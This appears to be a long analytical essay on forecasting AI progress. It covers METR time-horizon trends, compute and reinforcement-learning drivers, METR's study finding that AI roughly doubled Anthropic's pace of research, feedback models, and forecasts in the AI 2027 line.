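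The most important difference is probably whose working time is used to measure the tasks. METR describes its hours as close to what a newcomer would need, and the maintainers of its own code were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. If OpenAI's time estimates describe its own researchers, the same adjustment would reduce Naam's ratios from 33 and 41 to somewhere between 2 and 8. The remaining gap would be real but unsurprising, given messy tasks and stricter standards.

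The benchmark extrapolation is a smaller worry. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at about four hours, so reaching nine hours would take just over one more doubling. If a doubling took six index points instead of five, the OpenAI ratio would fall only from 33 to about 29.

The choice of 80% matters more, especially for growth. OpenAI reports that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Drawing METR's curve through each month's two success rates, with the tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a rough estimate of both horizons.

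| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is an extrapolation far below two hours, so its agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. But the contrast between the rows is informative. In the same data, the horizon grew almost as fast as METR's at one success rate and very slowly at the other, because the fitted curve became flatter. If the slope had stayed at its March value of about 0.69, both horizons would have doubled roughly every 4.2 months.

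According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the November data, OpenAI's version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year for its own models since August 2025. By Naam's rule, that is 1.9 doublings in seven months. The 50% horizon in the table doubled only 1.4 times and the 80% horizon 0.4 times. The gap therefore widened between March and October, by a factor of about 1.4 at 50% success and nearly three at 80%. This rough calculation supports Naam on the direction, but how serious the gap is for the forecasts depends heavily on which success rate one cares about.

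Some of the apparent slowness may come from a change in the tasks employees delegate. The Russian report includes OpenAI's warning that this may have happened as the agents improved. Success rates vary widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If employees gave agents equal amounts of each, the overall rate would be 52%. If they then moved to 30% monitoring and 70% coding, it would drop to 41% with no change in ability. Employees could also have shifted toward tasks the agents do better. A company could check whether its models had improved by rerunning a fixed sample of old requests on each new one.

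Errors in the time estimates also lower the 80% horizon. If the classifier mistakes a four-hour job for a 15-minute one and the agent fails, the failure is counted among the short tasks, where an 80% horizon is most sensitive. Impossible requests lower the horizon too. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent needs to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which cuts the horizon to just over a third of its length on the October curve. Naam's adjustment tries to correct for impossible requests. METR avoids both problems by choosing tasks that are clear and possible, which also makes them unlike a normal day at work.

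The ratio of 41 deserves less weight than the ratio of 33, because Google's chart covers only one period and can't show a trend. But Google's broader conclusions fit Naam's picture. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that some parts of it are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

Reactions to Naam's article have added little evidence so far. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites it as a sign that METR's chart and similar graphs can mislead, in response to a critic who had argued from them that very advanced AI must be close. By contrast, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, written before Naam's article appeared, Zvi stresses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as before. The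 two findings are compatible, since a capability index can rise faster while agents still fail at a fifth of 16-minute requests.

### Who does the planning

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to work on, through design and coding, to reporting the results. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total. This is weak evidence about ability, because a decision takes fewer words than a program and researchers may prefer to make decisions themselves. But it means the success rates mostly describe tasks that people had already chosen. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data also needed at least one human intervention, so a person was often revising the plan along the way.

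The agents did best on the kinds of work that required the least decision-making. TechRadar reports success rates between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects this division of labour to last. He argues that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the essential but hard-to-formalise work between those tasks. He cites software as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, which release software moderately faster as a result, but it is unclear how much users have gained.

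*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested what happens when agents have to do the in-between work too. A team centred at Princeton took the main research questions from two papers that weren't yet public and gave each to an AI agent, along with thousands of dollars for computing and six days to write its own paper. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

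The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, and many of the problems it found were failures of planning. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Both finished with more than half of their budget unspent and hours left, although they could see how much budget remained and had been told to use it. When their own AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, they added caveats to the paper and kept the same approach.

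Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the logs show an agent abandoning its best ideas on the first day and leaving half its budget unspent, which is bad resource management regardless of the reviewers' taste. METR's chart would not have revealed this, since few of METR's tasks give an agent a budget to manage.

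## What drives the growth and what could change its rate

Extending METR's trend line to 2030 assumes that the causes of past growth will continue at the same strength. AI companies have trained each generation of models with more computing power, or compute, found better algorithms, started training models by trial and error on tasks a program can check, and let agents use more compute on each attempt. More recently, models have been helping with the research. Any of these could slow down or speed up independently of the others.

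### Compute and the time horizon

Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew exponentially between 2018 and 2025, and at nearly the same rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple model of how the second could cause the first. The horizon H depends on

H = F(A·C),

where C is the compute that trains a model and A measures how efficient the algorithms are. Doubling either has the same effect. The algorithms improve according to

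dA/dt = k·A^(1−b)·E^λ,

where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ is how much more experiments help, b is how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, and k is a constant.

Dividing both sides by A gives A's growth rate, k·E^λ/A^b. This rate is steady only when E^λ and A^b grow equally fast, which means that A grows λ/b times as fast as E. If experimental compute started growing faster, algorithmic progress would speed up too, until the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas held it to a new steady rate. At recent growth rates, half the gap between the old and new steady rates would close within months.

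The last step is the function F. If horizons and compute both grow at constant rates, F has to be a power law, H ∝ (A·C)^γ. When training and experimental compute grow together at a rate g, the result is

growth rate of H = γ·(1 + λ/b)·g.

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. The paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and takes a value of 0.95 for λ/b from earlier work, so the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. The horizon doubles every 6.8 months if compute quadruples (two doublings) every year, and every 13.6 months if compute only doubles every year. The 6.8-month figure is close to METR's seven months, which modestly supports the model.

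To test whether γ is constant, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each come in several sizes, and mostly inferred the horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope fitted both families well. Once the researchers allowed each family its own level on each benchmark, the slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after they corrected for the larger Llama models being trained on too little text for their size. But the curve flattened slightly at the top, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive.

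They then used OpenAI's own spending forecast, reported in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On that path, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches that length seven years late. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them falls after the slowdown. If the growth rate halves at the end of 2028, a milestone due one year later arrives a year late, and one due four years later arrives four years late. Allowing for the flattening increases the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

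The derivation assumes that horizons have grown at a constant rate, but evidence since 2024 suggests that they haven't. If horizon growth sped up and compute growth didn't, something else contributed, and a forecast based on compute alone will miss the effect when that factor weakens or strengthens. The basic model also assumes that compute, rather than the number of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out AI systems that do research speeding up their own field without more chips. When they add human researchers to the model in an appendix, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That estimate wouldn't apply to AI researchers if their numbers could double overnight.

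### Reinforcement learning as a temporary boost

One explanation for the speed-up since 2024 is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent model to learn to reason in writing this way. The method requires tasks with checkable answers, so it should help most on tasks like those in METR's original suites.

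Expanding reinforcement learning also took little extra compute at first. Suppose it uses 1 unit of compute and the rest of training uses 99. Increasing it tenfold raises the total by 9%, from 100 to 109. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 199, and a third raises it to 1,099, about five and a half times as much. Once reinforcement learning accounts for a large part of the total, it can't grow much faster than the total does.

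Some forecasters argued on these grounds in early 2026 that growth would return to its old rate during 2026 or 2027. Two years of doubling every three and a half months, instead of every seven, leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, which puts them two years ahead of it. After growth slowed to its old rate, horizons would stay two years ahead of the old trend.

The first half of this argument has good support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several growth curves predicted data not used to fit them, on four measures of capability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

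The forecast slowdown hadn't arrived by November 2026. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, about as fast as the trend that was supposed to be temporary, and METR found that progress at Anthropic had become faster still. The slowdown could still come in 2027, which the forecast allowed for, but 2026 didn't bring a clear return to a doubling time of seven months.

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster. This doesn't fully rule out reinforcement learning as a cause, because a company can multiply the compute it uses for reinforcement learning by taking some from other kinds of training.

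### Running costs, money and electricity

Ord attributes much of the recent progress to companies giving a model more compute while it works on a task, for instance by letting it write longer reasoning. Training costs are spread over every customer, but someone has to pay for this extra compute every time the model does a task. Progress that depends on it will slow as the cost of running the model on a task approaches what a person would be paid to do it.

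Suppose an agent can finish a one-hour task for $5, and each doubling of task length triples the cost. A 64-hour task then costs $3,645, compared with $4,800 for a person paid $75 an hour. A 128-hour task costs $10,935 with the agent and $9,600 with the person, so using the agent for a task that long no longer saves money.

Epoch AI's work on prices supports a more relaxed view, because the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen quickly as models and chips have improved. In the example, the agent's cost relative to a person's rises by 50% with every doubling. With three doublings a year, prices would have to fall by a factor of 3.4 each year to offset that rise. If they fell faster, the longest tasks agents can do would become steadily cheaper relative to human work. If they fell more slowly, Ord would eventually be right. METR's speedrun trial slightly supports his view, since even the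 best agent gave worse value than people above $3,300.

When customers pay to use AI models, companies can spend that revenue on more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. If compute quadruples each year and the amount a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold, spending has to grow 2.9-fold a year, which revenue growth at these rates could cover. The slowdown may therefore come later than OpenAI's 2025 spending plan implied.

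Even with enough money, companies can't quickly get more electricity or chips, because power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build. If compute grows about fourfold a year and each watt does 1.4 times as much computing every year, a company that uses one gigawatt today will need about 8 gigawatts in two years and 23 in three. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho that lengthening lead times will slow the growth of compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, horizon growth would slow in proportion.

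### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that growth has been speeding up for a reason other than compute. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff held around fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

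METR's main published measurement is a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, Anthropic made about two years of its earlier progress in one year.

Naam's rule equates five index points with one doubling of the 80% horizon. Under that rule, a model line that gains 15 points a year doubles its horizon every four months, and one that gains points 1.9 times as fast would double it every 2.1 months. Faisal's figure of 3.6 months is much closer to the slower pace, although METR's chart covers several companies and Anthropic's index covers one.

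Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor was closer to 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreement within the METR team.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before without it. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

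The argument that AI caused the acceleration rests partly on ruling out other causes. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't easily explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, since Claude became able to write code unaided for hours around the time the scores began to climb faster. Timing is weak evidence by itself, because whatever else Anthropic was doing better that autumn would also have improved Claude's coding.

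People still run the research. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps as an assistant, and according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. One researcher whom Rodriguez quotes described giving Claude ten ideas at once to see which worked. This can speed up research a great deal without Claude planning any of it. The researcher still picks the ideas, though picking well matters less when each trial takes little effort.

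METR also considered whether limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute were likely to stop the acceleration in the next twelve months, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Even if the finding is right, it wouldn't contradict Whitfill and colleagues, whose projected slowdown begins around 2028.

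### How much the scores can show

The case for acceleration depends heavily on a few unreleased models that outsiders can't test. The acceleration is much harder to see in the models that Anthropic has released. Zvi accepts that someone who looked only at those could reasonably see a single step up with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models made that reading hard to defend. METR calls the unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express reports that their training finished between July and October. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes new unreleased models.

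Ord thinks the scores allow a different interpretation, because Mythos came from a much larger training run, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump. Rodriguez reports that Ord gets an acceleration of only 1.4 times after allowing for that jump. For example, if the index used to rise 10 points a year and rose 19 in the last year, but 5 of those points came from a jump that won't recur every year, the underlying rate is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the earlier rate.

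Ord's objection is compatible with METR's finding that training compute didn't grow faster. Compute can grow steadily on average while reaching models in uneven jumps, and a twelve-month window may happen to include a large one. The jumps would average out over several years, but we have only one year of data since the apparent change. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. He may be right, but outsiders can't judge whether the other reasons answer Ord's objection.

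METR's estimate also depends on the comparison. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across versions of the analysis, although Rodriguez says that almost every version came out near two. One of the low results is also 1.4, but it comes from including models from every developer and is unrelated to Ord's calculation. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A low starting rate makes the ratio much larger. If the earlier rise in the example had really been 13 points a year, the same 19 points would be an acceleration of less than 1.5.

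The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate improvement in messier work. METR warns that it could understate real effects too. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where models have begun to solve famous open problems while their test scores have hardly accelerated. She says the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to undermine it, but ended up convinced.

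Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's best evidence from a report of about 100 pages. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

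Anthropic had reasons to play the acceleration down as well as up. It was preparing to sell shares, and investors like fast progress, but its safety policy imposes obligations if AI doubles the pace of progress. In its August risk report, the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Rodriguez. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic now says in its latest share-sale filing that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models. McCandlish has promised the company's own analysis. The fact that an outside group reached a higher figure than the company had published is some evidence against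 the suspicion that the acceleration is marketing.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains step by step. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If these matter equally and experimental compute hasn't sped up, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress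 also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her guess for labour to about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, where users of the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company. Cotra's figure of 10 is also very uncertain, so its similarity to the poll result is weak evidence for either number.

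Earlier estimates were far lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, published before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimates that research engineering was 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, Kwa (2026) inferred that researchers' total output had more than doubled, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a standard economic model where coding counts for a third of research output, for example, eight times as much code produces 8^(1/3), or two, times as much research. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with his conclusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

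Better models could explain part of the rise from 1.6 to 10 within a year, but the estimates also measure different things. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a controlled experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative but hard to organise. Until someone runs one, estimates of how much AI affects researchers will depend on assumptions like Cotra's.

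### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI that speeds up research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Whether this keeps accelerating without extra compute depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. In July 2026 METR published a note by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models this feedback and asks whether it could be strong enough to sustain itself. The basic condition follows from the equation for algorithms once it includes research labour L:

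dA/dt = k·A^(1−b)·(E^(1−a)·L^a)^λ,

where a is labour's share in research. Suppose AI does all the research and its labour grows as A^s. If s is 1, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. With a fixed amount of compute, the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(a·s·λ − b). It rises over time only if

a·s·(λ/b) > 1.

Whitfill and colleagues use estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for a and 0.95 for λ/b, which make the left side 0.64·s. If s is 1, ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows, and progress on fixed compute gradually fades. For the left side to exceed 1, s has to exceed about 1.6, so each doubling of efficiency would have to about triple the useful labour. This could happen if the new AI researchers were better as well as more numerous. The inputs are rough, and modestly higher values for a and λ/b would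 reverse the result even with s at 1.

Feedback too weak to sustain itself could still nearly double the pace of progress while compute keeps growing. If AI did all the research (s = 1) and the compute used to run it grew at the same rate as other compute, algorithms would eventually improve 2.6 times as fast as compute, up from 0.95 times. Including the direct contribution of training compute, capability would grow about 1.85 times as fast as before. The similarity to METR's 1.9 is a coincidence, since AI is nowhere near doing all of Anthropic's research. The speedup would be permanent, but a slowdown in compute growth would still slow algorithms and capability in proportion.

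A year of data is too little to distinguish a lasting step up in the growth rate from the start of continuous acceleration. Cotra argues that the gains from AI must keep increasing just to hold the new pace, because researchers are running through the easy ideas faster. If Anthropic's scores continue along the same steeper line in 2027, AI's contribution will have grown about as fast as the difficulty of finding new ideas. If the line steepens again without a matching increase in compute, that would be much better evidence of self-sustaining feedback.

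### Deliberate pauses

Companies or governments could also slow the growth on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

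A temporary pause shifts the trend line to the right without changing its slope afterwards. If horizons double every four months and all companies stop for two months, three doublings take fourteen months instead of twelve. A line fitted across the pause would give a doubling time of 4.7 months, and a forecaster who didn't know about the pause might extend that slower rate for years. An agreed limit on the pace changes the slope. If horizons double every eight months instead of every four, after two years they are one-eighth as long as they would otherwise have been.

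A pause by one company slows METR's trend less, because the trend follows the best model from any company. If the leader pauses, its rivals can catch up, so the trend slows only if they were some way behind. A company could also keep training models but stop using AI in its research. If METR's 80% figure is right, that would slow Anthropic from twice its old pace to roughly 1.2 times that pace.

Companies can delay releasing a model while continuing their research. METR plots each model by its announcement date, so time horizons could seem to stall while unreleased models kept improving, then jump when one came out. During such a delay, the public trend would be weak evidence of how fast capability was growing inside the companies.

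## How a doubling time becomes a date

If growth is steady, the time until horizons reach some goal is

t = d × log₂(H* / H₀),

where H₀ is today's horizon, H* is the goal and d is the doubling time. METR estimates H₀ and d, but the forecaster has to choose H*.

Bengio's five-year claim doesn't name a goal, but we can calculate where his trend line would be by then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour in early 2025. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would double 8.57 times (60/7) in five years and reach about 380 hours. METR counts 167 working hours in a month, so "human level in five years" amounts to a 50% chance of finishing a software task that would take a newcomer a little over two months.

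### Dates for a month and a year of work

Models have since moved well ahead of that line. In spring 2026, the longest horizon METR could report was about 16 hours. A work-month is 3.4 doublings from there, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.0. At Faisal's 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach a work-month in 12 months and a work-year in 25. At seven months per doubling, they would take 24 and 49 months.

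By November 2026 the best horizon was probably nearer 40 hours. In Faisal's headline, AI finishes a week's worth of human work, and Todd estimated 30 to 40 hours from Anthropic's capability index. The table starts from 40 hours at 50% success and 8 hours at 80% success, since 80% horizons are usually about a fifth as long. The 4.2-month column uses the 129-day doubling time since 2023 from *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will start building software instead of buying it.

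| Goal | Success rate | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months | Date at 4.2 months | Date at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 50% | 2.1 | July 2027 | August 2027 | February 2028 |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 80% | 4.4 | March 2028 | June 2028 | June 2029 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 50% | 5.6 | July 2028 | November 2028 | March 2030 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 80% | 8.0 | April 2029 | September 2029 | July 2031 |

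The dates span four years, even though they all start from the same guess about today's models. If that guess is wrong by a factor of two, every date moves by one doubling time, at most seven months. The choice of goal and success rate matters more, because the hardest combination in the table is almost six doublings beyond the easiest. At the fastest rate, horizons would reach Bengio's 380 hours around November 2027, more than two years earlier than on his original line.

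Requiring a 99% success rate would push the dates back much further. The 99% horizon is about six to ten doublings behind the 50% horizon, depending on which success curve is right, so even at 3.6 months per doubling it would reach any target length two to three years later.

The figures above all concern benchmark tasks. OpenAI's success rates on its employees' own research requests gave much shorter horizons. At 50% success, the horizon was roughly 2 hours 13 minutes in October and doubled every five months. A work-month is 6.2 doublings from there, which puts it in mid-2029. At 80% success, the same data gave a horizon of 16 minutes and a doubling time of 19 months, which puts a work-month in 2041. The 2041 date is very unreliable, because its growth rate comes from two monthly readings extrapolated far below the tasks they describe. But the twelve-year gap between the two dates shows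 how sensitive the method is to the choice of success rate.

### Which horizon would count

Two months of work is a low threshold for human-level planning, since people plan and finish projects that last for years. Forecasters who have had to choose a threshold have usually set it higher. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, used METR's horizons to predict when AI would reach "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, at first thought this would take an 80% horizon of three years. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he then lowered the requirement to one year.

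That change is 1.6 doublings, which at a steady four months per doubling brings the date forward by about six months. In the same update, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. So a fair part of the shift could have come from him changing his mind about what the goal should be, a question that new model scores can't settle.

By August the group had lost confidence in the whole approach. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Their method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

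u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d).

If engineers are 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, successive doublings of that gain would make them two, three and then five times as fast. This speedup, or uplift, is closer than a benchmark to what the forecasters care about. But someone still has to decide how much uplift amounts to an automated coder, and most estimates of uplift rely on engineers' guesses about their own productivity.

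In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra argues that human time may also stop measuring difficulty when projects get very long, because they can be divided into smaller tasks. Fixing one failing test takes an hour and is almost impossible to share out, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game takes a day, and one person working alone is still probably the fastest way to build it, because its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project splits fairly well, with one person building the checkout page while another builds the inventory panel. A project that takes several person-years nearly always can and should be split. Very few year-long tasks are as hard to divide as fixing a bug, though Cotra suggests that a mathematician's year on one hard conjecture might be.

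If long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an AI system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size. Some copies would manage the project and assign the pieces, others would do them, and all would keep written records so that no copy had to remember everything. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a long project benefit from an understanding of the whole that tickets and documents don't capture. But agents are cheap to run and will do far more record-keeping than any human team would tolerate.

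One of her METR colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by team time instead, the calendar time a large team would need. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, team time and solo time are nearly the same. If team time grew only with the square root of solo time beyond 20 hours, a 40-hour task would take a team 28 hours, and a 2,000-hour project would take it 200. The increase from the task to the project is 5.6 doublings of solo time but only 2.8 doublings of team time. If AI systems' horizons doubled every 3.6 months in team time, they would progress from the task to the project in 10 months instead of 20, and METR's chart, which uses solo time, would bend upward.

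This argument matters for planning because dividing a project into pieces that fit together is itself planning. Cotra guesses that it might take two months to break a six-month project into parts that people could carry out without seeing the whole, which happens to be close to the 380 hours on Bengio's line. If her guess is right, a system with that horizon would succeed about half the time at planning a six-month project for others to carry out, and that could reasonably be called human-level planning. But the horizon would have to be measured on tasks of that kind, because a two-month horizon measured on writing software to someone else's specification wouldn't show that the system could write the specification.

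### Why some forecasters expect the line to bend upward

The case for superexponential growth starts from the argument that people have no finite time horizon, so an AI system that fully matched them couldn't have one either. Steady doubling always leaves the horizon finite, so if AI ever does fully match people, each doubling must at some point start taking less time than the one before.

The simplest version shortens each doubling by a fixed proportion. If the first takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

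d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months. As n grows, rⁿ shrinks toward zero, and the total approaches d/(1 − r). With a first doubling of four months and each one 10% shorter than the last, the limit is 4/0.1, or 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite. Writing T for the 40 months, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − t/T)^(−6.58),

where 6.58 is ln 2 / ln(1/0.9).

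This accelerating curve is hard to tell from an ordinary exponential for a long time. After 20 months it has multiplied the horizon by about 96, compared with 32 for steady four-month doublings. After 36 months it has multiplied the horizon by 3.8 million, compared with 512. Growing from a 40-hour horizon to a work-year would take 18 months on the accelerating curve and 23 on the steady one. The choice of curve therefore matters little if the goal is a finite horizon of a year or so, but if human level means an infinite horizon, only the accelerating curve gives a date.

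The 40-month limit also depends heavily on the 10% figure, which nobody has measured. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, the limit would be 80 months, and at 15% it would be 27.

The argument about people is sound about how the process ends, but it doesn't establish when. Horizons could double steadily for another ten years and then rise sharply once some missing ability arrived, such as learning on the job. Cotra's point about long projects gives a reason to expect that rise fairly soon, because going from one-year to two-year projects might require few new skills. But projects that last for months may test abilities that a 20-hour task doesn't, such as recovering from a bad decision made weeks earlier.

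A bend in the chart wouldn't necessarily mean that AI was improving faster, either. A flat stretch somewhere above 20 hours, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, would look like superexponential growth while it lasted. The data don't yet show whether growth is superexponential. METR found that a hyperbolic curve fits badly, but its analysis covers only models released by March 2025, before most of the recent speed-up.

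### AI 2027, its critics and its successors

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. One of the models behind it extrapolated METR's time horizons and gave a lot of weight to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

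The best-known criticism of that model came two months later, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a physicist who writes as titotal. One of titotal's complaints was that today's horizon hardly affects the result when the curve has this shape. In the formula above, with a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether models start from one second or 40 hours. Reaching a work-year takes 18 months from 40 hours and 36 months from one second, although that starting point is 144,000 times lower. If the doubling time stayed at four months, getting there from one second would take more than seven and a half years. The assumptions about growth therefore determine the date almost regardless of how capable today's AI is.

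Titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past horizons badly once combined with the model's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research, and that a graph the team had publicised didn't show the curve the model used. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of these corrections, and the team revised the model. He still defended superexponential growth as plausible, based on the argument about people's horizons, and pointed out that the team's forecasts also drew on judgment. Titotal's criticism doesn't refute the argument that the trend will eventually bend upward, but that argument doesn't justify assuming that each doubling will take 10% less time than the last, starting now.

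In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. This was in large part because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The new model used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) an automated coder would need. A form of the old dispute remained. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August that people disagree strongly about whether horizons grow superexponentially as effective compute increases, and that the choice of assumption can lead to vastly different predictions.

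### Forecasts in November 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier on 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Zvi quotes Lifland saying that his own median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030.

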